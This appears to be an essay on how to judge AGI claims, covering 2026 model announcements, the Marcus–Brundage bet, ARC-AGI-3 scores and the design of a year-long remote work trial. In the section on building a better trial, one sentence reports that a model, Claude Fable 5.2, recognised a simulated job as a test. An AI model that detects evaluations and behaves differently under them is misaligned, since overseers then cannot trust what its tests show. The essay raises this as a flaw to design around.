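According to Scientific American, GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. A friend of the article's author argued that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. He may well be right, but people in 1995 had not used it, while by 2025 anyone could talk to a chatbot for an hour and see it fail at something easy. Philosophers had also been arguing against the test for decades.

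Some people now want a much harder version of Turing's imitation game. Manifold's question about which year AGI will arrive requires a system to pass interviews of at least two hours. The judges must have PhD-level expertise in AI, and the human players must have PhD-level expertise in a science, engineering or mathematics. Turing never fixed a duration, so the longer interview doesn't contradict him. The question's creator considers a pass necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because a system might get through the interview and be unable to stay coherent for much longer.

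### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, Thompson (2026) published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. Brockman said that people might look back on this period as the time when someone created AGI, perhaps with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

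Brockman is more cautious elsewhere in the interview. According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in some sense the AGI era had already begun.

Two days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) links his statement to the launch of Astra. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived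 for certain tasks. The second claim is odd, since people normally call a system narrow if it is good only at certain tasks.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Nilsson's. Astra did extremely well on some benchmarks. For example, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, and played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly in one of two set-ups. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

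Many of the proposed tests are missing from this evidence. For the imitation game, the best-known test of machine intelligence, the society's table has no result from the model that supposedly marked the arrival of AGI and refers instead to results from earlier GPT models. It also refers to earlier models' results for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. The society believes that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

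Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced its most striking result, a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done together. An employer would face the same problem if a developer claimed a year's good work for one system after secretly passing the hardest tasks to another.

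Economists have suggested looking at the markets instead, Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Markets barely reacted to Huang's declaration. But this tests whether investors expect rapid growth, not whether a machine is intelligent. A system could have general intelligence and be too expensive to change the economy much.

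### What people change

Suppose a system keeps a bookkeeping job for a year and some of its colleagues still deny that it is intelligent. Anna points out that it was useless when the company asked it to negotiate with suppliers. Ben says that a truly intelligent system would have become finance director by now. Carla says that it never cared whether the books balanced.

Anna still wants to know whether the system has general ability, as she did at the start of the year, but she has learned that bookkeeping is a poor proxy for it. Most people who changed their minds about chess did so for the same reason.

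Ben has raised the standard from ordinary people to exceptional ones, since hardly any human bookkeeper becomes finance director within a year. The public standard for AI has moved similarly. Scientific American jokes that machines which had beaten humans at chess, Go and image recognition also had to solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human".

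In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explains to Musser that a machine's level of ability is separate from its breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman within a narrow range, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived when models began to master language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Ben's higher standard doesn't measure breadth, since a brilliant finance director might be hopeless at everything else. A company that wants to replace its finance director does need that standard, but it isn't testing for general intelligence.

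Carla has switched to another quality. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who use the term AGI now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. These questions may matter more than whether it can do a job. But a year of bookkeeping could not settle them, so the system's success is no reason to raise them.

In real disputes it can be hard to tell which change someone is making. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the robot college student test, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He may mean that Astra fails at original research, which is a checkable claim about its abilities. He could also mean that Astra is less creative than the best scientists, which would raise the level required, or that something is missing inside it even when its work is good. His 2012 test required only a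 degree, which many people earn without showing much creativity.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. His objection is about how efficiently the system learned rather than what it can do. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This seems right about skills the system already has. But a worker who needs ten times as many examples will fall behind in a job that keeps changing, so in a long work trial, slow learning would also make the system less able to do the job.

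### Telling a reasonable change from an evasive one

People had believed, roughly, that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him, so either it was generally intelligent or the belief was false.

The match alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. People could reject the belief because they knew from separate evidence that Deep Blue couldn't do anything except play chess. Without that evidence, their argument would have been circular, because they would have been calling the test bad only because a machine had passed it.

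Someone who drops a criterion after a machine meets it should be able to name something the machine still can't do that the criterion was supposed to guarantee. If a machine passes the bar exam, the objection that it invents court cases meets this standard, because anyone can check it and people expect a qualified lawyer not to invent them. The objection that the machine doesn't really know any law does not meet the standard until the critic explains what would be different if it did.

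A critic's reason for rejecting a criterion after a machine meets it should also apply to people. If one confident mistake shows that a system lacks general intelligence, then people lack it too, because everyone makes such mistakes. The critic should be willing to say what would count instead, preferably before the next model comes out.

A reason for changing the criterion is more convincing if someone gave it before a machine met the criterion, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did 39 years before Deep Blue's victory. But this can't be a strict requirement, because a method can be a shortcut even if nobody foresaw it. MIRI admits that a researcher in the 1960s might not have thought of mapping the roads before building a driverless car.

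A long series of changes deserves suspicion even if each one looks reasonable. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a task requires general intelligence, and a narrow machine then does it. She picks four more tasks, one after another, is 80% sure of each, and is wrong each time. If her confidence were justified and the cases were independent, she would be wrong five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. She may have been right to abandon all five criteria, but she is clearly bad at recognising which tasks require general intelligence, and should be much less than 80% sure about the sixth.

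Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Good was as wrong about chess as Hofstadter was, and anyone who announced AGI after each of these victories would have been wrong repeatedly. The remote-year test is a much broader criterion than chess, but its supporters should allow that it may also turn out to be a poor proxy.

### Retreating sceptics and falling bars

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues complain that after each success, sceptics predict failure just beyond what machines have already done. This is a fair complaint about anyone who said that language models could never do something and then, when they did it, simply named another task. Such a person's predictions should carry little weight.

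The complaint is less fair to someone who said in 2023 that the models of the time couldn't do a particular job. That statement can be true even if the models of 2026 can do the job, and acknowledging the improvement doesn't retract it. It also doesn't follow from the complaint that models can now do everything important. Epoch dropped its charting task when AI mastered it, which looks like changing the criterion, but its staff would still have rejected or sent back all the models' work on the other tasks.

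The complaint is also stronger if people once agreed on a clear criterion, and for AGI they mostly didn't. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the first on the subject, already described general intelligence as not a fully well-defined term. One of the clearer early definitions was Nilsson's, a system that can learn any of the jobs people do, and no model has been shown to meet it. Other early definitions were loose enough that, as Musser notes, AI met some of them several years ago.

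The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a more innocent explanation for why people keep revising their definitions: vagueness in a definition matters more as machines get close to meeting it. In 1958 it made no practical difference whether "human-level" meant the level of an ordinary adult or of the best expert in each field, because no machine was close to either. In 2026 there are systems between the two, and people who thought they agreed find that they don't. Similarly, a traveller leaving Edinburgh can just say she is going to London, but she needs an address when she reaches the outskirts, and looking it up doesn't change her destination.

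Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Daily Nous quotes them as saying there is no "bright line" for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, though people can still recognise clear cases. The dispute about Astra is partly over whether it is a clear case.

Vagueness also lets people make the criterion easier to meet, and Ng accuses AI companies of doing this. Musser similarly says that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines with every advance to keep them apart, but that the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

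OpenAI is a good case to check because its charter had already set a standard, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A summary of Brockman's remarks refers instead to the threshold most people would accept. In Epoch's trial a month later, none of Astra's work would have passed without changes. The trial was small, and Brockman was giving a personal opinion, but AI still looks some way from meeting the charter's standard.

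Huang's announcements are worse. He named no result that would have proved him wrong in March or September. As TechSpot observes, he also combined his praise of Astra with the news that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have another 400,000.

However, not everyone who says that AGI is here has weakened the criterion for it. Agüera y Arcas also works for a company that sells AI, but he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general. His definition is open to dispute, but he has kept to it since.

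### A bet on ten tasks

The obvious way to prevent such disputes is to write down the criterion before a machine can meet it. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Marcus is a well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

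| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and answer questions about it; do much the same with a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
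| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take the bet on financial grounds alone. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance.

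The bet's terms address several problems that also arise in a work trial. Ten completely separate systems can't jointly win the bet, although developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task. The cost must be modest, with a suggested limit for each task of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, provided the judges think AI could do it within those limits. A panel that both men accept decides the outcome and may consult anyone.

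A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks and lose. Readers of Marcus and Brundage objected that hardly any human could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, let alone also make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so a failure doesn't show that a system lacks it. The difficulty of the tasks would be a serious flaw if they defined general intelligence, because almost everyone would fail.

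Another reader worried that a system could pass by luck, because the terms don't specify how many attempts it may have at most of the tasks. A model that writes legal briefs without invented cases only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one such brief in five attempts. The mathematics task has had the opposite problem since Marcus and Brundage clarified it. The AI must now convert 20 papers out of 20, so a model that succeeds with 97% of papers would fail the task almost half the time.

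The same clarification also made the mathematics easier by restricting the papers mainly to those that rely on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics. Another clarification set the length and quality of New York Times obituaries as the standard for the biographies and obituaries. Both men published these changes long before the deadline, and neither was responding to a machine having just succeeded.

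Some tasks remain vague. One reader pointed out that 10,000 lines of code could be a routine website or a difficult compiler. Another had argued with friends about whether *The Sound of Music* presents the baroness as a Nazi sympathiser, and wondered what an AI should say when people can't agree. The reply was that the judges have broad discretion, and that a great answer would admit the difficulty and give considerations on each side.

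The bet was still open in late 2026. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of formalising mathematics, but it is one proof, and the task requires 20 papers from different fields. The judges might also have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. AGI Society records that when Huang announced AGI in September, Marcus answered by citing these ten tasks. He had not devised them to exclude Astra.

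One reader proposed adding a task close to the remote-year test, in which a machine would do everything a company's IT staff do for a month with no human help. This would include answering users' questions, installing updates and having a plan for when the updates go wrong. It would probably have been a better addition than a second literary prize, because many ordinary people do this work and few of the other tasks last longer than a day or two.

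### Markets on the drop-in remote worker

Prediction markets must eventually be settled, so their creators have to say how they will decide the outcome. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves to "yes" if, by 24 December 2027, the public knows that an organisation has created something that "roughly equates" to the worker Aschenbrenner described, even if the organisation uses it only internally. If Aschenbrenner says whether this has happened, the market's creator will accept his answer. Otherwise, the creator will use his own judgment.

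In December 2024 traders put the probability at 61%, but they disagreed about what they were betting on. One asked whether an AI software engineer would be enough or whether the worker had to be general-purpose, which would be much harder. Another was unsure whether a demonstration would count, or a service that companies could rent, or only the replacement of about half of all knowledge workers. That trader also doubted that a system would be "drop-in" if companies had to write and keep correcting detailed files explaining each role.

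Leaving the decision to Aschenbrenner doesn't specify what he should look for. He also has some incentive to confirm his own forecast. One trader put the chance at about 60% but said it would fall to around 50% if the market's creator decided alone.

The creator of the Manifold question about the year of AGI deliberately chose a flexible criterion. He had once expected that grandmaster chess, explaining jokes and solving FrontierMath problems would require AGI, and he didn't want another criterion that a machine could meet "on a technicality". He promised to explain his reasoning and, if necessary, to let somebody else decide. This flexibility helps preserve the question's intended meaning, but it also allows the criterion to change after a machine has met it.

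The discussion there also describes a stricter alternative on Metaculus. A single system must pass a long Turing test against expert judges, assemble a model car from the instructions, and reach fixed scores on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. Developers can't combine separate programs that each pass one part. These rules are much harder to reinterpret later, but they include requirements that may not matter. For example, a system that could do any remote job would fail if it had no robot arm to assemble the car.

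One commenter on the Manifold question noted that an AI that always admits to being an AI can't pass a Turing test. The question's creator suggested having the human players pretend to be artificial versions of themselves, so that every player would claim to be an AI and judges would have to look for missing abilities. This would change the rules, but for a reason given before any system had taken the test.

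### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to fix a criterion in advance in their contracts. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and some of its rights lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract of this size. In 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but a very profitable search engine would also meet this standard.

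Each company had a reason to interpret the clause in its own favour, since an early declaration of AGI would give OpenAI more freedom and a late one would let Microsoft keep its rights longer. The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 therefore required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

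The announcement did not say what test the panel would use. An independent panel removes the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to choose among the charter, the profit figure and their own views of intelligence, and billions of dollars would have depended on their choice.

The companies never had to put this into practice. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets this as the end of the "until AGI" clause. Brockman said in September that he thought AGI was here, but whether he was right did not affect the share of revenue OpenAI owed Microsoft.

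## Tests of generality and how they could improve a work trial

An expert panel that had to certify AGI would probably want to measure generality directly instead of inferring it from a job or a profit figure. Researchers have proposed several tests for this. None involves a job, but their designers faced many of the same problems as anyone planning a work trial, such as systems prepared specially for the test and unfair comparisons with people.

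### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn that definition into a formula.

They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to discover which actions bring rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

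An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its expected performance in all such environments, added up so that simpler environments count more:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

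The environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

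Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and it can't do anything in the others. It scores lower than a very simple agent that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one, because that agent could learn a little almost anywhere, even though it would be hopeless at chess. A system that excelled at one remote job and was useless elsewhere would also have a Υ close to zero.

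Legg and Hutter also consider how to compare quick starters with slow ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 points every turn. Another spends 80 turns exploring, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 points and the second only 36, but the second overtakes it after turn 640. A three-month work trial could similarly favour a worker who starts quickly over one who would do better in the long run.

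Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program that might describe the environment. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop with the right output. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ as a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the checks. A tester could estimate Υ by generating environments at random, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

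The weights are also open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change which of two agents ranks higher, and Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. An employer has a more practical objection, which is that an office would have practically no weight, because describing its staff, customers and databases would take an enormous program. An agent with a high Υ does well in most simple environments but might not be able to do office tasks such as handling a refund.

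### Learning unfamiliar games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. This idea led to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the third version in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn anything people can, as efficiently as they can.

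ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what counts as winning by trying a few keys and clicks. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that cultural knowledge would not help. They also checked for games that were too similar, which was probably the case if one program could play two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

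The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten for each game, and considered only games that at least two people finished the first time they saw them. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true only of people collectively, as with the jobs on Nilsson's list, and a single person might fail many of the games.

Scores depend on how many actions the player takes, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for taking fewer actions than the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

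The best score at the launch was 0.5%. By November some systems were close to 100%, but only with the right scaffold:

| System | Month in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

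ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups. With the standard scaffold, a model keeps from one move to the next only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. The later scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable 5.2's higher score, which ARC Prize lists without naming the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 from the same kind of memory.

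ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win with the standard scaffold, which also allows a fair comparison between providers. For a work trial, the higher scores are probably more relevant. People keep their train of thought from one action to the next, and an employer would have no reason to hire a system with its memory switched off. The memory features are also general, since OpenAI did not write them for these games.

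A scaffold that people build for particular games may not help on others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University built with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) announced a score of 100% for Claude Opus 5 with NVIDIA's agent software, compared with 30% for the model alone. But the 100% was on the 25 public games, where the foundation's demonstration program also scores 100% by replaying human moves.

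The foundation had good reason to keep the other 110 games private. When it tested Gemini 3 on older ARC puzzles, the model matched the numbers to the correct colours, although the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The foundation concluded that leading models' training had covered such puzzles very densely, whether or not anyone intended it. This is close to the shortcut Roitblat imagined. The foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones.

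With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even when it won. Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Legg and Hutter would not count this cost against Astra's intelligence. They point out that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

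ARC Prize does not treat a full score as "proof of achieving AGI", and says it made this clear at the launch. If so, it set this limit before any system had done well and isn't changing its standard now. In its post on Astra's results, it adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the world has neither.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology. The theory divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities, based on more than a century of research into how people's test results correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and gave each ability 10% of an overall AGI score. A system that scored 100% would match a well-educated adult.

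| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

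Both models are now old, but the breakdown is still useful. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. One test of this ability is whether a system keeps applying a person's corrections without a reminder, as a manager expects an employee to do. A system without this ability can do very well in a week-long trial but would find it very hard to do most jobs for a year.

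The total does not show such gaps. A system with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%, although a person who could form no new memories would struggle to keep almost any job. Weighting the abilities equally makes the score simple, but it counts speed, such as reaction time, as much as reasoning. The choice of abilities has the same weakness as giving IQ tests to machines, because the evidence that these tests measure general intelligence comes from people.

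Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two assessors could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their method measures human-level cognition and doesn't predict whether AI will automate jobs, so a score of 100% would not guarantee a pass in a work trial.

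### Tests of invention

None of these tests requires a machine to produce an important new idea. ARC Prize wants its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, to test invention and plans to launch it in early 2027, according to Faisal. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has proposed a much harder test ("'It's Soon'", The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

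This is an extreme case of the out-of-time testing that Hawkins recommends. A pass would be very impressive, since nobody could have prepared the system for a theory that didn't exist, but a failure would mean little, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. There may be too little text from before 1911 to train a modern model, and a single preface or footnote added later could reveal the answer.

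### Rating the remote-year test

Legg and Hutter also list the properties that a good test of intelligence should have. The remote-year test has few of them:

| Property | What it requires | Does the remote-year test have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence and not something related | Partly, depending on the job |
| Informative | The result is a number or several numbers | No, only a pass or a fail |
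| Wide range | It covers low intelligence up to superintelligence | No, everything below the job's standard fails alike |
| General | It applies to anything from a fly to an algorithm | No |
| Dynamic | It takes account of learning over time | Yes, if the job changes |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species | No, it favours systems used to human offices |
| Fundamental | New technology won't make it out of date | No, jobs change |
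| Formal | It has a precise definition, ideally in mathematics | No |
| Objective | It doesn't rely on human opinions | No, the employer decides |
| Fully defined | No part is left open | Only once someone has written the rules |
| Universal | It isn't centred on humans | No |
| Practical | It is quick and automatic | No, it takes a year |

Legg and Hutter judge that universal intelligence has nearly all of these properties except practicality. But some of the properties matter little here, because someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do human work needs a test centred on humans and doesn't need one that also works for flies. Legg and Hutter's argument for active environments also supports using a job as a test. They criticise tests made up of set problems because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

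The organisers of a trial can address most of the faults that matter by turning the result into a number, using more varied jobs, relying less on one person's opinion, and writing down the rules.

### Building a better trial

The organisers should begin by freezing the system. The developer hands over the model and its scaffold, and the organisers check throughout the year that neither has changed, although the system may keep notes. This prevents a false pass in which the developer's engineers learn the job on the system's behalf, as xAI's did for its virtual staff. However, the result will be out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold rose from 0.5% to 81% in eight months, so a system that finishes its year may be several generations old. Freezing also doesn't stop the developer from adding narrow skills before the handover.

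The organisers draw the job at random after the freeze, which can make a pass much stronger evidence of generality. They have to decide whether to draw from vacancies or occupations. Common jobs such as customer support will dominate if every vacancy has the same chance, while the result may depend on jobs that hardly anyone does if every occupation has the same chance. Legg and Hutter had the same problem when weighting their environments. There is no neutral answer, so the organisers should publish their choice before they see any system. They could also follow ARC and leave out jobs that are almost the same as others on the list.

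A random draw needs employers willing to take part, and the volunteers may have unusually simple or well-documented work. It will also sometimes select a job that a machine can't legally do, or one that depends on a website that bans AI accounts. Removing these jobs from the list beforehand avoids some false failures. But the draw can't settle whether a patchwork that covered every remote job would be intelligent, because such a system would pass whichever job came up.

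The system in Ng's test doesn't see its tasks until the work begins. The organisers of a year-long trial can also change the duties, on dates that only they know, to expose a system that has only mastered a routine. As in ARC-AGI-3, the speed of learning should count as well as the final result. If a new human employee needs four corrections to learn the duty and the system needs 40, the system has learned much less efficiently, even if their work is equally good in the end. However, the employer has to interrupt useful work, and the system might recognise an artificial duty as a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its simulated vending business. Searle could also still object that the system didn't understand the words, however quickly it learned.

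Throughout the year, the organisers log all human help. Software will miss some of it, such as explanations by phone, so colleagues also have to write down the time they spend helping. Suppose the system does work that would take a person 2,000 hours, while colleagues spend 500 hours finding and fixing its mistakes. The employer may be satisfied, but the system has saved only 1,500 hours of work. A log prevents false passes like Bob's, where someone else does the job, and shows when a manager has picked one good draft out of ten. But it also intrudes on people's privacy, and colleagues who know that every favour counts against the system may help it less than they would help a person, which could cause a false fail. Even a perfect log can't show whether the system could do a different job.

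The trial also needs human comparison workers. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI received the same information, and each person had only one attempt at a game. The comparison workers should likewise get the same instructions and surprise duties as the systems. Their results help the organisers discount a pass in a job that anyone could keep, or a failure in one that hardly anyone could.

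Hiring two people for comparison in each of 20 jobs, at $60,000 a year, would cost $2.4 million, though their employers would get useful work in return. Many of these workers would also use AI. Forbidding this would make the comparison artificial, but allowing it would mean comparing the system with a person who has a similar system to help. Hiring some people under each condition would solve this problem but cost twice as much. Neither solution would address Davis's worry that the same record may predict different things about a person and a machine.

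Finally, the organisers repeat the trial across employers, using copies of the same system, because a single result could be due to a manager who is lenient or dislikes AI. If the system keeps 16 of 20 jobs drawn at random, the share of all such jobs it could keep is probably between 56% and 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, but the trial needs five times as many employers. Because the copies share one provider, a single long outage could also spoil all the results. Even 1,000 jobs would cover only remote work, so passing wouldn't convince someone who thinks general intelligence also requires running a home or discovering general relativity.

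Organisers with little money should reduce the number of jobs before dropping the freeze or the random draw. Both are cheap, and without them a developer could prepare for the chosen jobs and keep repairing the system all year, so a larger trial would only measure the developer's efforts more precisely.
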